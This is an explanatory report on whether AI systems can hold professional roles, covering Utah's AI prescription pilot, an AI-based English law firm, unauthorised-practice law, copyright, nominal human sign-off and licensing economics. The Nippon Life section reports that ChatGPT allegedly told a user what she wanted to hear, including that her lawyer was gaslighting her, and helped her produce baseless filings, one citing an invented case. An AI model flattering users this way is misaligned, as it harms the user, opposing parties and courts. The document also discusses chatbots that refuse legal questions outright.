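Utah can waive only its own law. Federal law also reserves prescribing to licensed practitioners, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Doctronic is in a weak position because its business depends on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

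The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill by Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would remove the federal obstacle by letting an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe if a state authorised it by law and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. His similar bill of 2023 also lapsed.

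ABC News reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, "whether or not we want to call it that". He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants the systems to meet common standards first, as doctors must. Utah officials have put a similar idea to their medical board. The FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor the AI through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would police it afterwards.

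Most of what a licence does could be adapted to a machine. An AI can sit a far longer examination than any doctor, a list of permitted drugs can define its scope of practice, and an insured company can compensate an injured patient. Discipline would need the most redesign, because a careless doctor harms only his or her own patients, while a flaw in a model can affect every patient who uses it on the same day. But a regulator could suspend the model everywhere within hours, and a correction would also reach every patient.

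The harder problem is that a licensed AI could change after it is approved. Utah requires doctors to continue their education, but a doctor who takes a course is still the person who passed the examination, whereas a company can replace its model overnight. Mello warned that in Utah a developer might make significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than it faced at first, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A licence for AI should therefore cover a particular version for particular tasks, with a new test before any substantial update. Companies would complain about the delay, but automated testing should take far less time than training another doctor.

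## Legal practice by AI in England and the United States

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised its first AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law, and made the firm's solicitors answerable for whatever the software produced. It did this under its ordinary rules, whereas Utah had to waive parts of its licensing law before an AI system could renew prescriptions. Most American states allow only lawyers to give legal advice, and their courts have yet to settle whether a chatbot can break that rule.

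### How Garfield recovers a debt

Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded it with the physicist Daniel Long. Young's brother-in-law, a plumber, had been writing off unpaid bills because suing cost too much.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how the firm, Garfield, works. The user uploads the invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the legal time limit has passed, advises whether there is a claim, and checks company records to see if the debtor is solvent. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, and the letter identifies Garfield as an AI system. If the debtor disputes the debt, Garfield reads the reply, prompts the user for any missing facts and drafts a response. It can also prepare a court claim, which costs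 £50 according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*. It can then apply for judgment if the debtor ignores the claim, and assemble the documents and written argument for a trial.

The system may not take any step until the client approves it. Clients should catch factual errors, but a plumber, for example, is unlikely to notice a legal one. The system also may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. This restriction does little harm in a small debt claim, which usually depends on what the parties agreed and whether someone did the work, but it would severely limit a system that handled appeals.

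The SRA took eight months to approve the firm. It wanted to know how the firm would check its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest, and the firm agreed to closer supervision in the launch phase. Young started by checking the documents in live claims himself and planned to check only samples later, as Utah's doctors are meant to do. Named solicitors remain responsible for all the system's outputs "and for anything that goes wrong". The firm, described as the first "purely AI-based" one in England, had a team of about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister.

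In June 2026 Garfield won its first trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, was owed £7,000 by a client, who was represented by a solicitor and a barrister. Garfield prepared everything up to the hearing, including four witness statements and a response to a counterclaim. She then chose a human barrister, Dominic Li, to speak for her, and the judge awarded her the full sum. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) put her costs at about £400.

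By then users had started more than 600 claims, and Garfield had recovered or resolved over £500,000 for them, or roughly £830 per claim, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. The firm supplied these figures but did not say how many claims failed or how much of the money was "resolved" without being paid. The figures show that people will use the service, but not whether it does better than a solicitor or a claimant working alone.

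A second technology-only firm, Lawfairy, completed its first consumer case in November 2026, securing a UK visa for a Swiss national (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*).

### Legal information and legal advice

Some American states once had looser rules on who could practise law than they do now. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that New Hampshire let every citizen over 21 practise law in 1842, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the same right to every voter. Illinois already required a licence, and in 1841 its Supreme Court said the rule protected clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917, after companies had begun to compete with lawyers for routine legal work, Illinois also barred corporations from providing legal services.

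Rules against unauthorised practice of law now cover much more than appearing in court. New York's highest court counts "the rendering of legal advice and opinions directed to particular clients" as practising law. Only a lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's problem, though anyone may explain it in general terms.

Suppose a tenant in the Bronx is behind with her rent and receives a notice to pay within seven days or face eviction proceedings. She asks a chatbot what to do, and it replies that a New York landlord must normally demand unpaid rent in writing and allow at least 14 days before going to court. This is legal information that a library leaflet could include.

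She uploads the notice, and the chatbot tells her that the notice is defective because it gives her only seven days, that she should raise this as a defence if the landlord sues, and that she can keep her money for now. A neighbour who told her this as part of an organised advice service would be practising law. The chatbot has added very little law to its first answer, but it has applied the law to her notice and recommended a course of action.

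The second answer can also hurt her, because the landlord can serve a correct notice next week and she will still owe the rent. If she has the money, paying may be the surest way to keep her home. A good lawyer would ask whether she can pay before discussing the defect.

England draws the line elsewhere. Its Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain activities, such as conducting litigation, and leaves most legal advice open to anybody. (Immigration advice is an exception under a separate law.)

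| What an unlicensed helper does for a tenant | New York | England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explains how evictions work | Allowed | Allowed |
| Publishes a guide listing common defects in notices | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tells her that her own notice is defective and what to do about it | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Conducts her court case for her | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Garfield needed authorisation because it conducts claims for its clients, whereas a chatbot that only advised an English tenant would not. In both countries people may also represent themselves and use any software they like to help. An Oxford doctoral student with no legal training represented himself with AI's help and won a claim against the energy company SSE, which had tried to charge him for a defunct meter (Rose, 2026, *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*).

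The American distinction between personal advice and general information made sense when personal advice took an expert's time and general information came in books. A chatbot can turn general information into personal advice in a few seconds when a user attaches a photograph.

### Upsolve's free-speech challenge

The New York nonprofit Upsolve tested the distinction with people instead of software. It wanted to train volunteers, including John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, to give free help to people sued by creditors. Defendants in these cases can answer by ticking boxes on a one-page form, but the boxes refer to matters such as unconscionable contracts and the equitable doctrine of laches. The volunteers would ask simple questions and recommend which boxes to tick, but would not draft pleadings or go to court.

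Both sides agreed that this would be unauthorised practice. Upsolve argued that the ban violated its right to free speech, and in 2022 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing it against the project. The Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025) overturned that order. The court accepted that legal advice is speech, but held that New York's rule does not depend on the content of the advice and so had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026.

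Judge Lewis Kaplan had by then applied the moderate test and dismissed the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He wrote that Upsolve was free to publish its whole training guide, but that the state could restrict individual advice because people are most likely to rely on it. The volunteers might qualify for an exemption if they completed two semesters of law school and found an approved programme run by lawyers.

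Two semesters is a lot of training for helping someone tick boxes on a form. Kaplan acknowledged that lighter requirements might work, but under the moderate test he could not strike down a law for that reason alone. His ruling is therefore much stronger evidence that New York's rule is constitutional than that it is good policy.

Upsolve's lawyers promised to appeal. Wimer (2026) quotes one of them, Betsy Sanz, who said that New Yorkers already get such advice from "bartenders, barbers, and even chatbots". This is awkward for the state, because a pastor with a reviewed training guide may not tell a parishioner which box to tick, but the parishioner can ask ChatGPT the same question.

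The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, backed the appeal in June (Berry and Greenberg, 2026, *Brief for Amicus Curiae Cato Institute in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants and Reversal*). *Chiles v. Salazar*, a March 2026 case about a therapist, may also help Upsolve. In it, the Supreme Court refused to treat a ban on certain talk therapy as mere regulation of professional conduct (summarised by the National Association of Attorneys General). But that ban targeted one viewpoint, whereas New York's rule applies whatever the pastor recommends. Even if Upsolve wins, an AI company would still have to persuade a court that free speech protects a chatbot's answers too.

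### DoNotPay, Nippon Life and New York's chatbot bill

American authorities have had more success against false advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) faulted the company for never testing whether the service performed like a human lawyer and for not retaining lawyers to check its quality. The final order, issued in 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing the service to a real lawyer without evidence. The order did not address licensing. A company whose service did well in proper tests could presumably advertise the result.

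In March 2026, the American subsidiary of the Japanese insurer Nippon Life filed a complaint accusing OpenAI of practising law in Illinois without a licence (Nippon Life, 2026). Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024 and promised not to sue again. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. She allegedly gave his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he had. She dismissed her lawyers and, according to Nippon Life, used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, one of which cited an invented case. According to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, the insurer is seeking $300,000 in damages plus $10 million in punitive damages.

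OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit in May, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, while also describing it as a helpful tool that improves access to justice (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). These two positions are compatible, although Kalish thinks they conflict. A legal textbook is also useful without practising law. OpenAI's main difficulty is that ChatGPT, unlike a textbook, allegedly read a client's letter from her lawyer and told her he was wrong.

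OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT lacks the knowledge and intent to induce anyone to break an agreement. This addresses the claims about the settlement and the abuse of court process, but it is much weaker against the licensing claim, because an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would be liable whatever the friend intended.

Nippon Life's suit also has problems. The company sued under the older Illinois statute, which bars any "person" from practising without a licence, rather than the 1917 ban on legal practice by corporations, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. Courts have usually described these rules as protecting the client, but Nippon Life is Dela Torre's opponent. The case was still pending in October 2026.

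The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (S7263, 2025) would let users sue the company behind a chatbot for damage caused by answers that only a licensed professional could lawfully give. The company could not avoid liability by telling users that the chatbot isn't human, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. For example, a Bronx tenant could sue if she lost her home because a chatbot miscounted the days to a deadline.

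The sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, presents the bill as a measure against impersonation (Gonzalez, 2026, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*). Her example is a chatbot that says it is a doctor or a lawyer. But the text also covers chatbots that make no such claim, which is the main complaint in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). The law firm Dechert says the bill could expose some companies to more liability than similar laws in other states. The cheapest way for a company to comply would be to make its chatbot refuse legal questions, which would leave the tenant with nobody to ask about the notice. A law that made companies liable for careless answers, but let them defend themselves by showing that the answer met a lawyer's standard, would help her more.

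### Competence and invented cases

Nippon Life concedes in its complaint that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. The version tested, in 2023, was an early one. Exams are a narrow test, but AI systems have also done well on practical tasks. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI put about 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialised legal tools and a group of lawyers. The AI systems scored between 74 and 78 per cent and the lawyers 69 per cent.

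Those models are old, so the gap has probably widened. But the questions were complete and clearly written. A frightened tenant may not mention that she paid part of the rent in cash, and the Oxford study of medical chatbots found that people often leave out important details. Nobody has shown in a large trial that tenants who rely on a chatbot keep their homes more often than tenants with a lawyer or with no help.

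The best-known evidence against legal AI is its tendency to invent cases. The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited invented cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented material had more than 500 entries by November 2025. People representing themselves submitted many of the filings in those cases, but licensed lawyers signed a large share.

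Big firms have made the same mistake. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Pinsent Masons misled the High Court in *Cork v Smith* (2026) after relying on search results from an AI system, and reported itself to the SRA. In *Munir*, an immigration tribunal dealing with false citations in two cases warned lawyers that failing to supervise AI would probably lead to a referral to the regulator.

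The count of 500 filings with invented citations does not show what share of AI-assisted filings contain them. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18 per cent of filings by people without lawyers, so the 500 may be a small fraction of the total. The count also includes only the inventions that somebody noticed. It is a weak argument for licensing in any case, because these lawyers were licensed and still filed the citations. Software can check whether a case exists more reliably than a tired associate can. Checking whether a real case supports the point is harder, and lawyers got that wrong long before ChatGPT.

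### Duties, privilege and insurance

A lawyer's licence made more difference once a mistake had been made. A court can fine the lawyer, report them to a regulator and, in the worst cases, end their career. It can also punish people who represent themselves, but a tenant who trusted a chatbot has no licence to lose and often has no money to pay a fine.

Lawyers also owe the court a duty not to mislead it or bring baseless claims, even if the client insists. Dela Torre's lawyer gave her unwelcome advice. According to Nippon Life, ChatGPT told her what she wanted to hear, and the insurer and the court had to deal with the result. This is the strongest reason for keeping someone with a duty to the court in the process, and it would apply even if an AI system knew the law perfectly. A developer could train a model to refuse to help with hopeless claims, but its customers might prefer one that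 didn't.

A solicitor's duties to a client are hard to transfer to a chatbot. A solicitor normally can't act for both sides of a dispute, but a Bronx tenant and the landlord trying to evict them may both be consulting the same chatbot. The conflict may be harmless, since information from one conversation need not reach the other, but no rule currently requires the developer of a general chatbot to keep the two separate.

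A more immediate gap is privilege, which lets clients keep their discussions with a lawyer out of court. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court refused to extend privilege to accountants who give legal advice, and said that any change was for Parliament. A tenant who tells a chatbot that she sublet a room may therefore have to disclose the conversation to her landlord in a lawsuit. Garfield's clients are safer because they are dealing with a law firm.

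Insurance is the easiest of these to arrange. English firms must carry it, and a limited company such as Garfield needs cover of at least £3 million per claim. An insurer can price the risk of error at least as well for a system that handles thousands of similar cases as for a solicitor.

### Unmet need and lawyers' incomes

Critics of the American rule say that it protects lawyers from competition and leaves everybody else without help. Debt collection makes up about a quarter of the lawsuits in New York's state courts, and in 70 to 90 per cent of these cases the defendant never responds and loses automatically, according to the Second Circuit. Some of those defendants owe nothing. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. In a brief to the Supreme Court,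 Karanjia (2026) called the gap "acute and pervasive" and described states that already use trained nonlawyers.

A rule that protects people from bad lawyers does little for those who would not have had a lawyer anyway. Without a chatbot, they would usually not respond at all, and a defendant who returns a badly completed form is often better off than one who returns nothing.

The profession replies that people can lose rights by following advice they don't know is bad. When the SRA approved Garfield, Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, welcomed the prospect of cheaper services but called safeguards essential (Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025)). This concern is hard to dismiss as self-interest, because a group of legal aid and civil rights organisations supported New York against Upsolve, and they have little income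 to lose to free advice for people who can't pay. However, the NAACP, the oldest civil rights organisation in the United States, took Upsolve's side.

Garfield complicates the argument because it helps creditors. England has licensed this AI system, which makes it cheap to sue over a debt, while New York forbids a volunteer to help the debtor answer. Young argues that defendants benefit too, since they receive properly presented claims. That is true of defendants who respond, but if most don't, as in New York, cheaper claims will mainly produce more default judgments, and debtors will need an equally cheap way to reply.

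Young also says that Taquidir's case disproves the idea that AI takes work from lawyers, because without Garfield she would not have sued and Li would not have had a brief. He is probably right about claims this small. But he had earlier told Legal Futures that law firms liked Garfield because it let them handle more debt claims without recruiting staff.

### What an AI system would need to act alone

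Some jurisdictions have loosened the rule for software. In 1999 a federal judge banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer from sale in Texas as unauthorised practice. Within months the state legislature exempted legal software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer. Utah's Supreme Court has run a programme since 2020 in which approved companies can test services that would otherwise break the rules, and Arizona lets people who aren't lawyers own law firms. The International Bar Association's *Future of law* mentions similar trials in Canadian provinces.

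None of these makes an AI system the licence holder. Texas comes closest to letting one work without a lawyer, but its exemption dates from a time when software filled in forms, and a court might not extend it to a chatbot that recommends a strategy. The exemption also requires only a disclaimer, so the tenant would get advice without privilege, insurance or anyone accountable for it.

For an AI system to act without a lawyer in England, Parliament or the SRA would have to let a company conduct litigation without a solicitor. The company could provide most of what the solicitor now does by insuring itself, keeping clients' information confidential, and accepting a duty to the court that a judge could enforce with fines or by suspending the service. Parliament would have to extend legal privilege to its clients. American states would need to make much the same changes, and to replace the distinction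 between legal information and legal advice with a list of tasks that a tested system may perform. Answering a debt claim on a standard form would be a sensible first task to list, since the usual alternative is losing by default.

Speaking in court would probably be the last part of legal practice that AI takes on. Li called advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise", as a barrister might be expected to, but clients seem to agree for now. In a survey of more than 4,000 British and American consumers cited by Law360, only 4 per cent would trust legal services provided by AI alone. That figure may rise quickly once people have won a few cases with AI.

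## Whether these rules keep people in their roles

The AI-based law firm Garfield has to employ solicitors however good its software becomes, but copyright law doesn't require anyone to hire an illustrator. When the US Copyright Office refuses to register an AI-generated picture, the applicant can still use it but can't rely on copyright to stop others from using it too.

### A $5 picture and a $2,000 picture

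Suppose a company needs a picture of a fox, and an illustrator would charge $2,000 for one that looks as good as a $5 AI picture. The company should hire the illustrator only if exclusive rights and human origin are together worth at least $1,995 to it. A café that wants the fox for its menu gains almost nothing from exclusive rights, so it will use the AI picture. A board-game publisher might see a 10 per cent chance that a rival will copy the fox and cost it $30,000 in profit. Exclusive rights are then worth about $3,000 to the publisher, so it will hire the illustrator.

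The publisher could spend less, though, by paying an artist $300 to redraw the fox's face over the AI picture. American law would protect the artist's changes. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) defends this outcome, arguing that copyright should cover only what the person added. If the face is the part a rival would want to copy, $305 buys much of the protection that $2,000 would. The copyright rule would still create work for an artist, but only about an afternoon of it instead of a week.

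Exclusive rights are worth most to companies that own famous characters. Disney planned to put an AI-generated copy of Dwayne Johnson's face on his cousin's body for a few shots in its new *Moana* film, and Johnson agreed. But Disney's lawyers worried that the studio could not claim to own every part of the result. After 18 months of intermittent negotiation with an AI company, none of the footage was due to appear in the film, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. Ownership was one reason, but the lawyers also worried about data security, and Disney dropped AI from another film because it feared bad publicity during union negotiations. Techdirt's *Disney Scraps Deepfake Dwayne Johnson After Lawyers Panic About The Public Domain* therefore goes too far in concluding that the lack of copyright protects actors better than any new law could.

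Denying copyright to AI-generated work does much less to keep people in their roles where sellers earn little from exclusive rights in any one work. Someone who uploads hundreds of cheap e-books can make money from them without suing copiers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that the influx of AI-generated titles depressed sales of books by people. This clearly lowers human authors' incomes, but the overall effect on welfare is unclear because readers may gain from lower prices and greater variety.

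| Rule | What happens to a buyer who uses AI anyway | Human work the rule secures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No copyright in AI-generated material | Others may copy the result | Work for buyers who value exclusive rights highly, and some retouching |
| Human-only prizes and bylines | The work loses a prize or a place in a journal | Work by people who want the prize or the byline |
| Disclosure | The audience finds out | Whatever the audience will pay extra for |
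| The Writers Guild's pay rule | A studio that hires a writer still pays the full fee | Paid work on scripts that a writer revises |
| Professional licence | The provider may be breaking the law | At least one licence holder, for an unspecified amount of time |

### The minutes behind a signature

A licensing rule makes a person legally necessary, however little the automated alternative costs. Even if an AI system could renew a prescription for a cent, a clinic in a state that requires a doctor's decision would still have to pay a doctor. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, call this work "accountability labor" and observe that the law, rather than the market, sustains demand for it. But laws that require a doctor's decision rarely specify how long the doctor must spend on it.

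Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to ProPublica, the insurer Cigna used software to compare each claim with a list of tests it accepted for each diagnosis, and its doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

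That comes to 100 hours of work, so the legal requirement to use doctors created almost no work for them. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Cigna's target for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance was four minutes, according to a later ProPublica report, and some of its doctors complained that this was too short. Even at that pace, the 300,000 rejections would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, who developed the system, acknowledged that manual reviews would have meant hiring many more doctors.

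Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It says that the process speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and that a doctor can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code. Patients had already received the tests, so the rejections cost them money rather than treatment. These points make the practice less harmful, but nobody can exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds. The software was just a list of codes, so it didn't take advanced AI to reduce the doctors' role to a formality.

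Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' total time. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on decisions has 360 minutes to divide among them.

| Decisions a day | Time for each | What the reviewer could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 15 minutes | Read a short file and look something up |
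| 90 | 4 minutes | Read a summary and check a few facts |
| 720 | 30 seconds | Skim the summary |
| 18,000 | 1.2 seconds | Click |

Lawyers at the Superior Court of Los Angeles also spend roughly four minutes on each debt case in which the defendant has not responded. Court staff receive up to 30,000 of these cases a year. The files average 55 pages, so a lawyer would have to read about 14 pages a minute to finish one. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that the court had decided for the creditor. In 4 per cent, the creditor should have received no judgment, and in another 10 per cent the amount should have been lower. The researchers' assistants took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 cases would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000.

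AI can also help reviewers work properly. Worledge and colleagues built a tool that checks each legal requirement and highlights the evidence in the file. Among 66 law students, those with the tool were about 26 per cent faster and 6 per cent more accurate. If court staff saved the same share of the 14.1 minutes, they would still need more than ten minutes per case, so the court could both use the tool and hire more lawyers.

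Hiring more reviewers alone may not keep up where AI lets anyone submit more. Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. He cites evidence that patent examiners who get less time per application search less and grant more patents, including weaker ones. The calculation applies less well to prescription renewals, because AI doesn't increase the number of people with high blood pressure.

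A legislature that wants a reserved role to involve real work could cap the number of decisions each reviewer can make per day. With a cap of 90, a company making 9,000 decisions a day would need 100 reviewers, however fast its software was. This would make the service more expensive, and companies prefer to pay for sign-off without real review because it avoids that expense.

### Who takes the blame

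An employer may also want a person in the process so that there is someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human operator protects the reputation of the system.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators made mistakes, but the plant's designers had not given them the information they needed,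 and its managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. The driver was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been streaming a television show. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, watching the road for hours in a car that usually drove itself.

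If AI companies must have a licensed person sign for their systems, they may start hiring people mainly to absorb liability, a risk McGurk and Khachaturov call "liability laundering". Such jobs could pay well, because a sensible professional would want a high fee for risking a career on decisions that nobody had time to check. Clients would have somebody to sue but no extra protection from mistakes. Utah has promised not to discipline doctors who only lend their names to Doctronic's renewals, which at least keeps those doctors from taking the blame for the system's mistakes.

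### How well people check automated advice

More time doesn't guarantee a better check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Even specialists working in their own field gave up correct judgments. A real product with so many errors would probably lose its users' trust, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to hospital practice.

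Ordinary people do much the same with chatbots. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave volunteers reasoning problems and let them consult an AI system that the researchers had sometimes set up to be wrong. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. In another experiment, the researchers offered some participants 20 cents for a correct answer and told them at once whether they had been right. PsyPost reports that these participants rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20 per cent. So people can check better if they have a reason to, but a doctor who approves a renewal seldom learns whether it was a mistake.

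Software agents make the problem worse by repeatedly asking for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop attending to what they approve. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) admitted skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. They also said they checked less when the stakes were low or they trusted the AI, which is often a reasonable use of limited attention.

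Having a doctor check an AI system's prescription renewals becomes worse value as the system improves. Suppose the system makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 renewals, and the doctor catches a fifth of the mistakes, about the share of wrong advice that Shaw and Nave's volunteers rejected. The doctor then prevents one mistake in every 5,000 renewals. If each check takes four minutes and the doctor's time costs $120 an hour, that comes to $40,000. If the doctor also rejected 7 per cent of the correct recommendations, as the volunteers did, about 350 patients would have a sound renewal refused or delayed. Doctors should do better than volunteers solving puzzles, but the cost of each prevented mistake will still rise as mistakes become rarer. That cost could be justified for blood thinners but would be hard to justify for acne cream.

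*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to keep reviewers alert. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the AI's, give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and have a colleague audit some of their approvals. An employer could also plant known errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans their staff examine. All of this takes time, so reviewers whose role had become nominal would have real work to do again.

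### What the public wants people to do

Customers may prefer human work even where no rule requires it. The largest study of this preference is an October 2025 working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, who surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants judged each occupation twice, first assuming the AI of the time and then assuming an AI that outperformed people at lower cost.

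Participants supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with existing AI and 58 per cent with better and cheaper AI. Most of the resistance was therefore about performance and faded once people assumed that AI would do the job well. For 12 per cent of occupations, participants found automation morally repugnant however well it worked. For the remaining 30 per cent or so, they neither supported full automation nor ruled it out on principle. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, also reports nearly universal support, at 94 to 96 per cent, for AI that assists human workers.

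*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) measured the repugnance of using AI in different occupations on a scale from 1 to 7. At the extremes, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64 and administrative law judges 5.62, while file clerks scored 2.17. These scores fit the Illinois ban on AI therapy better than the evidence about safety does, but they are rough because each occupation received only about 25 ratings.

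The study measured opinions rather than purchases, and people often buy things they disapprove of. Someone may tell a survey that only a human should be a therapist and still talk to a chatbot when no therapist is available. The label experiments found a preference for human writing, but it was far too small to persuade many customers to pay 400 times as much for a fox. McGurk and Khachaturov expect verified human work to sell at a premium because cheap AI output will make it scarce. They concede that this market may support only a small number of livelihoods, which seems right, since scarce work can't provide an income for most of the people who now do it.

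Friis and Riley also found that the occupations the public most wants to protect tend to pay more and employ disproportionately white and female workers. If legislators reserved jobs for humans according to public opinion, they would protect therapists and judges more than file clerks, who will probably find it harder to get another job.

### The economics of licensing

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied the effects of licensing by comparing workers in the same occupation, such as opticians, between states that license it and states that don't. According to Clement's (2020) summary, *The (negative) value of a job license*, licensing raised average wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but cut employment in the occupation by 29 per cent.

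Customers thought licensing improved quality, but their greater willingness to pay offset only 80 per cent of the rise in prices. If licensing added $10 to a bill, customers valued the improvement at about $8. Workers lost more, because higher wages made up for only 60 per cent of what it cost them to qualify. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12 per cent, and workers bore 70 per cent of the loss.

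These figures support the complaint that licensing protects insiders. People who already hold a licence earn the higher wage without paying to qualify again, while newcomers spend years and money qualifying, or give up. Licence holders also have the strongest reason to lobby to keep the rule, and they often sit on the boards that enforce it.

Defenders of medical and legal licensing can reply that the study provides little evidence about those professions. Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so Kleiner and Soltas had no state without licensing to compare, and a bad surgeon does more damage than a bad optician. The objection is fair, but it also means nobody has shown that licensing does more good than harm in medicine and law.

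The study also compares licensed people with unlicensed people, so its findings may not apply to AI. Licensing cut employment by keeping out people whom customers would have hired. If customers can use software instead, removing the rule may leave nobody with the job. A licence requirement can therefore reduce human employment in an occupation today and increase it once AI can do the work. Customers would also pay more. At $120 an hour, a four-minute review adds $8 to a renewal and a 20-minute appointment adds $40, while the AI might cost a few cents. Many patients could afford $8 but would skip the renewal at $40.

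Letting nurses and pharmacists do more with AI's help, as the Nairobi results suggest they could, would reduce that cost without removing people altogether. Doctors would have reason to oppose this almost as strongly as they oppose AI.

### Reserving roles on purpose

Some people would keep roles for humans even after AI did them better. The simplest reason is that most adults live on their wages. But a reserved role makes customers, including sick people, pay for those wages. A government could instead tax the profits from AI and share the money with everyone, including the file clerks whom no licence protects. The best reply is that those payments would depend on future governments, while a law that requires a doctor supports doctors' wages as long as it stays in force.

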